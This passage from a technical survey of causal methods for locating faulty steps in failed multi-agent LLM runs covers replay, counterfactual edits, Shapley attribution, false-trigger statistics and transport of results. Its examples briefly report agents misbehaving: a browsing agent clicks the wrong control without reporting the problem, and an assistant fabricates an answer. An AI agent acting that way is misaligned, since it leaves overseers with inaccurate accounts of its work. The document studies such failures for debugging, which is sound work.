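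- In 9 runs, the system had tried several plans, each with its own error.
- In 5 runs, two agents shared the mistake. In one, a supervising agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
- In 7 runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of runs where the label was certain and 7% of runs where it was uncertain. A method could score lower for disagreeing with the annotators even if correcting the step it identified would make the run succeed.

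### Reasoning over the log

Some methods read only the log, which makes them cheap and lets testers use them on systems that nobody can rerun. One of these is DCFA, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, designed to look beyond the most conspicuous mistakes. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists suspicious steps and draws a graph of how the steps depend on one another. It adds an arrow only if it judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one.
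2. From this graph and the full log, the model proposes a decisive error.
3. A model running locally writes a corrected version of the run. To assess step i, it joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i and predicts the final answer.
4. DCFA scores the step by how much closer its correction brings the predicted answer to the right one. It follows the arrows in both directions from the first proposal, collects steps with positive scores and chooses among them.

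DCFA never reruns the system, so the later steps in the log stay the same after a correction. If it corrected the delivery date in the reader's text, the planner's original note with the wrong date would still be in the log. The predicted refund might well be wrong even if the planner would have paid correctly given the right date. This probably makes DCFA more likely to select steps near the end of a run. In one example, a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, a supervising agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up an answer at step 12. DCFA selected step 12. Only a rerun with complete definitions at step 8 could show whether the assistant would then have answered correctly. DCFA also requires the right answer to the task, which a tester may not have for a failure in live use.

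Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead learn a causal graph from the logs. Their algorithm, CDC-MAS, describes each step by features such as its technical difficulty and the consistency of its text. It uses independence tests to find possible causal links, estimates each step's effect on the outcome, and simulates what would have happened if the step had gone well. They state that, with unlimited data, the algorithm finds the true graph if the Markov and faithfulness assumptions discussed earlier hold and a summary of the task and the system's configuration captures the confounding. Deterministic components can violate faithfulness, and the logs are not enough to confirm that the summary captures the confounding.

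Another problem with their method for finding the responsible agent is that it reverses the direction of the data flow to get the causal graph. They justify this with an example in which one agent passes bad data to another, whose analysis then fails. But the first agent's error causes the second agent's failure, so the causal arrow points the same way as the data. Reversing the arrows did improve the results. The method identified the correct step in 36.2% of the short runs with the reversal and 28.1% without it. However, they set aside only a tenth of Who&When for testing. If the scores come from that tenth, they cover about 13 short runs, and a difference of 8 points is about one run.

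Cha and colleagues predict what a replay would find without performing it. To get training data, they removed events from recorded runs, replayed the runs with a deterministic procedure and measured how much the outcome and the later events changed. They then trained decision trees to predict these effects from 13 features, such as an event's position in the network of messages. On types of run that the trees had not seen, the five events they ranked highest included 93% of those that replay had found most influential. Five events chosen at random included 45%. (The paper elsewhere gives 89% as an upper bound, so the two figures evidently come from different calculations.)

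These predictions can help testers decide which steps to replay first, but they don't show that an event caused a particular failure. They may also be less accurate on production systems, because most of the runs were question-answering, summarising and programming exercises that the researchers had converted into replayable logs. Cha and colleagues trained a similar model on the human labels in Who&When, using simple features such as each message's position and length.

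AgenTracer combines replay with log reading. According to Shah, its developers replaced actions in recorded runs with correct ones, replayed the runs, and used the results to train a model. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, diagnoses new failures by reading the log alone.

The scores below come from different papers and are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
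|---|---|---|
| Random step | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| CDC-MAS | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Decision trees of Cha and colleagues | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| DCFA, best of six language models | 53.2% | 24.1% |

On the short runs, DCFA leads clearly, and its average over all six language models is still 44.8%. On the long runs, a score of 24.1% means 14 correct answers out of 58, while choosing the longest step gives 11. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 15% to 37%, so the benchmark is too small to rank these methods on long runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues also raised GPT-4o's score on the long runs from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidance to the prompt.

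### Editing a step and continuing the run

Rerunning the system after an edit gives stronger evidence, because later components can respond to the change. DoVer, a tool by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, uses log reading only to form a hypothesis, which it then tests this way. It splits a failed run wherever the system made a new plan. For each part, a language model identifies a suspected faulty step and rewrites the supervising agent's plan or instructions. DoVer then replays the run from that step three times with the edit in place.

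The reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on two harder sets of web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on mathematics problems. The researchers also classified each of the 234 hypotheses about the web tasks:

| Verdict | Requirement | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three reruns succeeded | 49 |
| Partially validated | Too few successes, but at least two reruns followed the edit and made clear progress | 16 |
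| Refuted | At least two reruns followed the edit but made little progress | 46 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 123 |

Most of the inconclusive results occurred because the agents didn't follow the edit. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the agents solved three of the previously inconclusive tasks with DoVer's edits.

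An edit that makes a failed run succeed doesn't prove that the edited step was at fault. If the tester tells the planner to confirm the delivery date with the customer, the refund will be right even if the reader made the original error. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that several different edits could each fix the same run, so a failure may not have a single responsible step.

The edited run might also have succeeded without the edit, so a tester needs the unchanged rerun described earlier. Ma, Zhang and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise the answer after the run has ended. Neither method rescued any of 26 failures, but that doesn't show how often unchanged reruns would have succeeded. If unchanged reruns had a 30% success rate, at least two of three would succeed 22% of the time, and DoVer would then count a useless edit as validated. At a 10% success rate, this would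 happen 3% of the time.

Chance could matter most for the mathematics problems. The system failed on only 214 of 2,400 problems at the first attempt, and many of those may be problems it usually solves. The 49% repair rate is therefore hard to interpret without rerunning the unchanged system on the failed problems.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step in turn instead of relying on a hypothesis from the log. A language model writes three corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

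Only the 201 repairs on a programming benchmark come from running the corrected code. For the other three benchmarks, according to the paper's main text, a model predicted the outcome of the corrected run. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web-search benchmarks and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could judge.

CausalFlow's prompt for writing corrections includes the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate per correction by 21 percentage points on difficult search questions and by 6 on medical ones. It raised the rate by 6 points on programming tasks, so leaked answers don't explain the repairs there. But the programming tasks are a weak test of locating the faulty step, because the runs had few steps to choose from. A follow-up experiment tested an average of only 1.4 steps per failed program. A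 method that repeatedly revises the whole program repaired 80% of the programming failures, compared with CausalFlow's 41%.

Counting a step as responsible after a single success can also blame a step by chance, because each failed run involves many attempts. The mathematics runs in the follow-up had about eight steps each, so three corrections per step would make 24 attempts. If a useless correction succeeded 2% of the time, at least one of the 24 would succeed in 38% of failed runs. A tester could guard against this by repeating each successful correction several times and comparing the results with unchanged reruns.

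### Redrawing a step

Shah's Causal Agent Replay can test a step without anyone writing a correction. It replays the run many times from the chosen step, has the same model make that step's decision again each time, and compares the failure rate with the recorded outcome. Because nobody adds a hint or a better instruction, new information can't explain a change in the outcome.

Redrawing an early step redraws all the later ones too. Suppose the support agent's decision to pay is wrong 30% of the time, and its other steps add no errors of their own. In a recorded run that ended in a wrong refund, the results would be:

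| Redraw from | Failure rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 30% | 70 points |
| Decision to pay | 30% | 70 points |
| Call to the refund tool | 100% | 0 points |
| Confirmation message | 100% | 0 points |

The lookup has as large an effect as the decision only because the agent makes the decision again after the lookup. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here, that step is the decision, the last point at which sampling again could have prevented the failure.

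A weakness of this rule is that the step it selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent backs out of 5% of wrong payments when it redraws the call to the refund tool. With 20 reruns, the confidence interval for this effect would usually include zero, so the rule would select the decision. With 200 reruns, the interval would almost always exclude zero, so the rule would select the call. A tester can avoid this problem by also comparing neighbouring steps. In this example, the failure rate is about 30% when the agent redraws the decision and 95% when it redraws only the call, so the decision matters far more.

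Redrawing also can't reveal an error that a component makes every time. If the reader always garbles the date on a particular scan in the same way, and the planner always pays the wrong amount when it sees that date, redrawing changes nothing. Every step then has a measured effect of zero, and the tester has to use another of Shah's operations, such as replacing the reader's text.

### Sharing responsibility between steps

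Some failures need two bad steps. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. In the recorded run, both did. The failure probability then depends on which steps keep their recorded actions:

| Steps kept as recorded | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only one | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Together, the two recorded actions raised the failure probability from 0.09 to 1, an increase of 0.91. If the tester redraws one step and keeps the other as recorded, the probability falls from 1 to 0.3. Measured this way, each step has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects add up to 1.4, more than the total increase. If the tester instead starts with both steps redrawn, restoring one recorded action raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3. Each step then has an effect of 0.21, and the two effects add up to 0.42,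 less than the total increase.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages over the orders in which the steps could be fixed at their recorded actions. With two steps, each has an equal chance of coming first or second, so

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\bigr] = 0.455.$$

The two shares add up to the expected total of 0.91. Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on a simulated failure with the same total and a third step that had no influence. The tool estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two real causes, and a total of 0.909. The rule for single steps would select only step 2, although both causes contributed equally.

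A long run has too many combinations of steps to test them all, so Causal Agent Replay samples random orders of the steps and pairs each with its reverse to make the estimate more stable. Some combinations make little sense as runs. For example, the agent might resample its decision and refuse a refund, while the tool still follows the recorded call and pays the refund. The estimate would then depend partly on how later steps handle a contradiction that may never occur in use.

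Shapley shares also don't predict how much a repair will help. In the refund pipeline, the planner's share is about 18 points and the reader's is about 13. The reader's share is that low because correcting the reader lowers the failure rate by 27 points if the planner is left alone, but not at all if the planner has already been corrected. Repairing only the reader would therefore lower the failure rate by twice the reader's share. A tester should choose a repair by comparing the failure rates after each correction, and can use the shares to describe how much each component contributed.

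The evidence that Causal Agent Replay works is still limited. Shah's numerical tests all use small simulated systems with known causes to check the calculations and the sampling. The paper also demonstrates the tool on a support agent with simulated services, but this demonstration doesn't measure how often the tool finds the right step in real failures.

### Repairs that chance would have produced

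In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how often failures disappear without a targeted repair. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks, which gave 536 failures, and had people label where each run went wrong. They then compared several ways of retrying.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the task with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
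| Ask the system to reflect on its failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Have a critic review the failed answer | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with guidance | 1 | 20.1% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than starting again. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed, even though the temperature was zero. A single run after a repair is therefore weak evidence of whether the repair worked.

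The targeted method repaired nearly three times as many failures as restarting, using a third of the attempts. It looks for symptoms such as repeated actions or a conflict between a plan and its result. When it finds one, it restores the run up to that point and adds an instruction suited to the symptom. The interventions at random and last steps weren't guided by symptoms, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of better instructions.

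The table also lacks unchanged replays from the suspicious steps, but another experiment in the study suggests how often these would succeed. When Luan and colleagues replayed runs from the labelled failure step with no repair, 81% reproduced the same failure, so at most 19% could have succeeded. That upper limit is almost as high as the targeted repair rate, but the true figure is probably much lower. Full restarts avoided the original failure in 32% of attempts but repaired only 6.9% of failures within three attempts, so most of the changed outcomes were different failures.

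These results make some published repair rates more convincing than others. DoVer's success rate of 17.6% on the harder web tasks is well above that of restarts in the same framework, Magentic-One, which repaired 8.8% of failures in three attempts, or about 3% per attempt. The tasks and language models differed, so the tester can't subtract one rate from the other, but chance probably explains only part of these successes. Chance could explain much more of DoVer's 49% success rate on mathematics problems, which the system usually solved at the first attempt. For CausalFlow, the predicted outcomes and the many attempts per failure make the contribution of chance hard to estimate.

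The repair test for CDC-MAS had a more useful control. Ma, Zhu and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had a language model repair the step that CDC-MAS identified, and continued each run from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random repairs and 15.4% without any repair. Since all 50 runs had originally failed, the 15.4% presumably comes from running them again. Random repairs therefore added about 3 points and targeted repairs about 22. If we treat the results as 50 independent runs per method, the gap between targeted and random repairs is a little over two standard errors, so a larger test could give a noticeably different figure.

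Even a correct final answer doesn't show that the original fault has been fixed. In one task that Luan and colleagues studied, the system had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages it retrieved didn't contain the necessary weather records. After a restart, the system still lacked those records but answered 30% from general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. To confirm a repair, a tester has to check whether the system obtained the missing records as well as whether its answer was right.

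## Checking a claimed trigger before relying on it

Some harmless conditions look like triggers because the runs that included them happened to fail, just as some failures disappear by chance after a useless repair. A search that tries many conditions will usually find several of these false triggers.

### False triggers from a long search

Suppose the pipeline pays a wrong refund for 12.5% of requests, and a tester tries 200 harmless conditions, such as payment by card or a weekend timestamp, on 20 requests each. Each condition has 2.5 failures on average, but a 3.1% chance of six or more. About six of the 200 conditions will therefore have a measured failure rate of at least 30%, more than double the true rate. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) explains that if m independent tests each have a false-alarm probability α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)<sup>m</sup>, which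 is 99.8% here, with m = 200 and α = 0.031.

The tester could require stronger evidence for each condition. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the accepted risk of a false alarm, say 5%, by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a condition would need at least 10 failures in 20 runs to pass. Alternatively, the tester could treat the search results as a shortlist and test each candidate again on fresh runs. The table compares these rules for a real trigger that raises the failure rate to 25%.

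| Rule | Harmless conditions reported, on average | Chance of reporting the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more failures in 20 runs | 6.2 | 38% |
| 10 or more failures in 20 runs | 0.01 | 1.4% |
| 6 or more in 20, then 240 fresh runs | 0.02 | 31% |

The last rule assumes seven candidates, a correction for seven tests and, for comparison, another 240 runs without any of the conditions. It removes nearly all the false triggers but can't recover a real one that the first 20 runs missed. Shortlisting every condition with at least four failures would keep 77% of such triggers, but it would let through about 47 harmless conditions, and testing those would take more than 11,000 runs.

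The fresh runs should use new requests. If the tester reran the same 20, a condition that happened to get difficult requests would look harmful again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe the same problem in prompt tuning, where the winning prompt's score can be too high if it is measured on the same questions used to choose the prompt. They use separate questions for the final evaluation.

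A tester with many candidates may accept a few false triggers if most of the reported ones are real. The false discovery rate is the average share of reported findings that are false. To keep it below q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the condition were harmless. It finds the largest k for which

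$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and reports the first k conditions. With seven candidates and q = 10%, a single finding needs a p-value below 1.4%, but if all seven are real, each needs only to be below 10%.

Language models that search for patterns in other models' behaviour make many false discoveries. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on questions like when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model decided for itself which patterns were real, the false discovery rates were between about 0.4 and 0.95. The researchers then used half of each method's queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them. This reduced the rate to around the target of 0.1, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

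Madras and colleagues use e-values in place of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative score whose average is at most 1 if the condition is harmless, so a large score is evidence that it is harmful. A tester can multiply the e-values from successive batches of runs and stop at any time, and the procedure remains valid however the conditions are related. These guarantees require stronger evidence. Under one conversion they allow, e = 0.5/√p, a single finding among seven candidates would need a p-value below 0.005%. They use a more powerful version where possible.

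### Why the winner's effect is too large

Even when the best-looking condition is a real trigger, its measured effect is probably too large. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises because the search favours conditions under which the system also happened to fail more often by chance. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the exaggeration among statistically significant results grows as the test's power falls. By a rough calculation, significant results overstate the effect by about 12% on average at 80% power and more than double it at 20% power. For clinical trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a significant result from a trial of median power overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9.

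If fresh runs are too expensive, the tester can shrink the estimate towards zero. Let s be the standard error of a measured effect and τ the standard deviation of the true effects across all the conditions. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero, the best estimate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} \times \text{measured effect}.$$

Suppose the system failed in 6 of 20 runs under one condition, which is 17.5 percentage points above the base rate. The standard error with 20 runs is about 7.4 points. If the measured effects of all 200 conditions have a standard deviation of 8 points, chance explains most of that spread, and τ² is about 8² − 7.4² = 9.2. The multiplier is then 0.14, which reduces the estimated effect from 17.5 points to about 2.5. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, applies this kind of shrinkage to the best candidate in each round and notes that the shrinkage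 also acts as a correction for testing many candidates.

The bell curve is a doubtful assumption here, since a pipeline may have two strong triggers and 198 conditions with no effect. The formula would then shrink the real triggers far too much. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments, and none was best in every case. When the treatments differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate did best. Shrinkage is therefore more useful for deciding which conditions to rerun than for replacing the reruns.

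### Checking the causal model

If the claimed effect comes from logs, more runs won't correct a wrong graph, but the tester can check the independences that the graph implies. Here, it implies that scans and conflicting dates are independent among accounts of the same type. If 58% of business requests with scans had conflicting dates, compared with 42% of those with text files, the graph would be missing an arrow or a common cause, such as a careless office.

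Foster and colleagues point out that software can generate such tests from a graph. Their graph describes how the system should behave, so a failed test may mean that either the graph or the system is wrong.

Passing these tests doesn't prove the graph right, and some graphs imply no independences to test. For example, if account type affects both the invoice format and the refund, and the format also affects the refund, every pair of variables is directly connected, so no data on them could contradict the graph. Clark and colleagues accept that causal inference generally depends on assumptions that nobody can test in practice, and recommend graphs partly because they make those assumptions visible.

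Two other common checks test the calculation. The placebo treatment check replaces the suspected trigger with a randomly generated one, whose estimated effect should be about zero. The random common cause check adds a column of random numbers and adjusts for it as if it were a confounder, which should hardly change the estimate. If either check fails, that suggests a programming error or an unstable model.

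Neither check can detect a missing confounder. In the example with 2,000 requests, account type alone produced the 9-point gap between scans and text files. If the tester didn't know the account type, a random placebo would still have an effect near zero, and adjusting for random numbers would leave the gap at about 9 points, so the analysis would pass both checks.

A better placebo is a real feature that can't affect the refund but has the same confounders as the suspected trigger, such as the signature block that business customers often use. If signatures still appear to raise the failure rate after adjustment for the recorded confounders, the adjustment is missing a confounder. The size of this apparent effect doesn't show how wrong the estimate for scans is, because the missing confounder may be more closely related to one feature than to the other.

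### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The E-value described earlier is one kind of sensitivity analysis, for ratios of failure rates. A similar calculation works for differences. In the first section's example, scans raised the failure rate by 6 points after adjustment for account type. Suppose the logs don't show which orders are complicated. If complicated orders raise the failure rate by γ in either format, and are more common among scans than among text files from the same type of account by δ, they add

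$$\text{bias} = \gamma\,\delta$$

to the estimated effect. If 50% of scans but only 20% of text files involve complicated orders, then δ = 0.3. Complicated orders would have to raise the failure rate by 20 points to account for the whole 6-point effect, since 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The tester can judge whether this is plausible by comparing it with a known confounder. Account type inflated the raw gap from 6 points to 12.4, so a hidden confounder would need to add nearly as much bias to explain the remaining 6 points. The tester should repeat the calculation for the lower end of the confidence interval. If the interval runs from 2 to 10 points, complicated orders that raise the failure rate by only 7 points would be enough to bring zero inside it.

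For comparison, the adjusted failure rates of 11% and 5% give an E-value of 3.8. A tester who assigned the invoice format at random doesn't need either calculation.

### Errors of an automatic judge

A tester who runs thousands of requests may use a language model to judge whether each refund was right. If the judge catches a share s of the wrong refunds and mistakenly marks a share f of the correct ones as wrong, a true failure rate p appears as

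$$p_{\text{reported}} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

When s and f are the same under both conditions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (s − f), so a real trigger looks weaker than it is. But the judge may make more mistakes under one condition than the other, which can produce a measured effect even when the true effect is zero.

| Requests | True failure rate | Wrong refunds caught | Correct refunds marked wrong | Reported failure rate |
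|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5% | 80% | 10% | 18.75% |
| With a real trigger | 25% | 80% | 10% | 27.5% |
| With a harmless condition that confuses the judge | 12.5% | 80% | 20% | 27.5% |

The real trigger and the harmless condition have the same reported failure rate, and more runs would only measure that rate more precisely. Conflicting dates could easily confuse a judge because, like the planner, it has to work out the delivery date.

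People can separate the two cases by checking a random sample of the judge's decisions under each condition, without knowing which condition they are reading. The tester can then estimate s and f for each condition and calculate the true rate as (p<sub>reported</sub> − f)/(s − f). By the sample-size formula given earlier, telling a 10% false-alarm rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 correct refunds per condition. For this pipeline, avoiding the judge is easier. The tester wrote the test requests and knows the true delivery dates, so a short program can calculate the correct refund and compare it with the payment.

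### Planted faults

Researchers can test a search method by planting a fault and checking whether the method finds it. For example, they could make the component that reads scans change the delivery date on 30% of them. They would then know the trigger and the faulty component with certainty, which is rarely possible with natural failures.

A method can do well on planted faults because they are unusually easy to find. If a planted fault raised the failure rate from 12.5% to 80%, the rule of six failures in 20 runs would find it almost every time, but the same rule finds a trigger that raises the rate to 25% only 38% of the time. A planted fault also usually affects one component and matches a feature the tester has already listed. Shah's simulated failures, for instance, have known causes among a few steps. A natural failure may need several components or depend on a feature nobody has thought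 of.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how much the size of an effect matters. Its method, JANUS, takes a list of yes-or-no properties of test questions and reports those linked to a higher or lower error rate. It shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the questions to judge what chance could produce, then checks the selected properties on questions it has set aside.

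In a set of 160 questions about linked tables, the researchers deliberately made some questions require more lookups. The language model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five more, four of them closely related to it. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

The benchmark errors may still have had a pattern. Repantis and colleagues planted effects of different sizes in simulated data and found that JANUS confirmed a difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. With the sample sizes of the first two sets, the difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations. With those of the third, it had to be about 46 points. Planting faults of several sizes is much more informative than planting one large fault.

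Researchers should also test a method on data that contains no real patterns. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors on one of the benchmarks, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the same final check.

### Whether the test set is adequate

Foster, Wild and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Test Adequacy*, ask when a test set is large and varied enough to support an effect estimate. Code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, is little help. It stayed almost constant in their experiments as they added runs, even while the estimates were still changing. Their method uses bootstrapping:

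1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the test runs at random, allowing repeats, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Estimate the effect from the new dataset and record whether the test passes.
3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Calculate the share of passes and the kurtosis of the estimates, which measures how much of their distribution lies far from the centre. On the scale used here, a bell curve has a kurtosis of 0.

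With enough data, the estimates from resampled data should form a bell curve, which has a kurtosis near zero. One test of Covasim checked whether the number of contacts between people affects infections. With 50 runs, the test failed on the original data and on all 100 resamples, which could suggest a fault in the program. But the kurtosis was 2.55, a sign that the tester needed more data. With 800 runs, the kurtosis was 0.003 and every test passed.

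In this example, the paper's histogram for the 50 runs shows estimates that differ only at about the 17th decimal place, although the confidence interval was wide enough to include zero. Resampling 50 varied runs should spread the estimates far more. The resamples may have contained the same runs in a different order, in which case the kurtosis of 2.55 describes rounding errors.

In the main experiment, Foster and colleagues planted faults in three scientific models by making small changes to the code, then counted how many the tests detected. Test sets with a kurtosis near zero detected more faults, but the correlations were weak, at 0.23 for kurtoses below zero and −0.17 for those above. One reason is that many tests checked only whether an effect was positive or negative. Replacing an addition with a multiplication can leave the sign of the effect unchanged, so the test still passes. The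 researchers also warn that the planted faults may not resemble real ones.

Kurtosis describes the shape of the distribution, not its width, so an estimate can be very imprecise even when the kurtosis is near zero. A tester should therefore also look at the confidence interval. The tester has to check overlap separately, because resampling can't reveal which kinds of requests are missing from the test data. If every test request came from a consumer account, so would every request in the resamples, and the kurtosis could be close to zero without any evidence about business accounts.

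### What to report

The research offers limited evidence on how well causal methods find triggers in practice. Of the 27 studies that Ma and Eisty reviewed, 17 use causal methods to interpret test results and 17 use them for debugging, with many doing both. Only 8 use them to design tests and 2 while running tests. Many of the studies rely on small benchmarks or simulators, and the reviewers call for broader benchmarks and clearer reporting of uncertainty. A tester who claims to have found a trigger therefore needs to give the evidence for that particular trigger. For conflicting dates, a sound report would state:

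- **Change:** how the tester made the dates conflict, and how often a placebo edit caused failures.
- **Result:** 60 wrong refunds in 240 requests with conflicting dates and 30 in 240 with consistent dates, a difference of 12.5 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 19.
- **Search:** 200 conditions tried and seven retested on new requests, including those that failed the retest.
- **Assumptions:** for an effect estimated from logs, the causal graph, the variables adjusted for and the strength of hidden confounder that would explain the effect away.
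- **Judge:** who or what decided that a refund was wrong, with error rates for each condition.
- **Setting:** the versions of the components and the policy index, and the mix of requests.

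## Judging whether a result holds outside the test

Suppose a tester finds that conflicting dates raise the rate of wrong refunds by 12.5 percentage points. That figure describes the test requests and the components as they were during the tests. If live requests differ, the effect may be larger or smaller, even if the tester made no mistakes. Applying a causal effect measured in one setting to another is called transport, and *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) explains when it is possible.

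### Marking the differences on the graph

The tester starts with a causal graph that applies both to the tests and to live use. For every mechanism that may differ between the two, the tester adds a selection node, drawn as a square, with an arrow into the variable that the mechanism produces. Pearl and Bareinboim call the result a selection diagram. If live traffic has a different mix of accounts, the diagram is

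$$\square \to A \to F \leftarrow D,$$

where A is the account type, D is whether the dates conflict and F is whether the refund is wrong. There is no arrow from A to D because the tester sets the dates at random.

Leaving out a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both settings. No square points to F here, so the diagram implies that the pipeline treats accounts of a given type the same way in live use as in the tests. An unnecessary square can only make transport harder, so it is less harmful than a missing one.

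Suppose half the test requests come from each type of account, but 90% of live requests come from business accounts.

| | Wrong refunds, consistent dates | Wrong refunds, conflicting dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Consumer accounts | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Average in the tests (50% business) | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| Average in live use (90% business) | 18.5% | 37% | 18.5 points |

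The last row comes from the transport formula, in which a star marks a probability in live use:

$$P^*(F{=}1 \mid do(D{=}d)) = \sum_a P(F{=}1 \mid do(D{=}d), A{=}a)\,P^*(A{=}a)$$

For conflicting dates, this gives 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%. The failure rates come from tests already run, so the tester only has to measure the share of each account type in live traffic. The estimate is less precise, however, because 90% of the weight now falls on half the tests. With 240 test requests under each condition, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 19 points for the original effect and about 8 to 29 for the transported one.

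Conflicting dates double the failure rate in both settings only because they double it for each account type. When the ratio is the same in every subgroup, it carries over from one setting to the other without reweighting.

More generally, the tester can reweight by any set of variables that the trigger doesn't affect, if they block every path from the squares to the failure once the tester sets the trigger. The failure rate is then the same in the tests and in live use among requests with the same values of these variables and the same kind of dates.

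### Which differences matter

Customers may send conflicting dates more often than the tester did. The square then points to D, and the tester can ignore it when transporting the effect. This is because setting the dates in an experiment overrides whatever normally determines them. Conflicting dates will cause more wrong refunds in total, but their effect on each request stays the same.

A difference in a variable that merely correlates with account type is harder to interpret. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York. If the effect depends on age but the researchers recorded only language skills, a difference in skills between the cities could mean that New Yorkers are older, which would change the effect, or that they learn languages earlier, which would not.

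The signature block raises the same problem in the refund pipeline. Suppose the logs leave out the account type, and signatures appear in 80% of business messages and 20% of consumer messages. The effect of conflicting dates is then 17 points in test messages with a signature and 8 in those without. If 74% of live messages have a signature, reweighting gives 14.7 points. But if the share is 74% because business accounts now send 90% of requests, the true effect is 18.5 points. If it is 74% because a new mail app adds signatures to many consumers' messages, the effect is still 12.5 points. The reweighted figure is wrong in both cases, and one can't tell from the share of signatures which explanation is right.

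Sometimes live use differs from the test in a step between the trigger and the failure. Suppose customers photograph their invoices with phones, and the reader garbles the date on 60% of these photos, compared with 40% of the tester's scans. As before, when a customer's dates conflict, the refund is wrong 72% of the time if the invoice date is garbled and 5% if it is intact. The failure rate for photos with conflicting dates would then be 0.6 × 72% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 45%, compared with 32% for the scans. The tester only has to measure how often the reader garbles dates in live use. This calculation assumes that no unrecorded feature, such as a crowded invoice, makes both garbling and planner mistakes more likely.

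Now suppose the company has replaced the planner's language model. A square points directly to F, with no recorded variable between them, so the old failure rates can't establish how often the new planner fails. The tester must measure the new planner's response to conflicting dates, either in an experiment or from the new system's logs with back-door adjustment. The reader hasn't changed, so its garbling rates are still valid. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting an effect as large as the old one takes about 80 business requests per condition, compared with about 430 consumer requests. It makes sense to start with business requests when they make up 90% of the traffic.

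For more complicated graphs, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether an effect is transportable. The tester must still decide where to put the squares, which Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph.

### What the calculation assumes

The variables must mean the same thing in the tests and in live use. Suppose the business accounts in the tests all belonged to large firms, while many live ones belong to self-employed people who write like consumers. Both kinds of account have A = 1, but the 20-point effect may not apply to the self-employed. The trigger's meaning can also change, since real customers may contradict themselves in ways that the tester's templates don't cover. Reading fifty live messages with conflicting dates would be a quick way to check for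 this.

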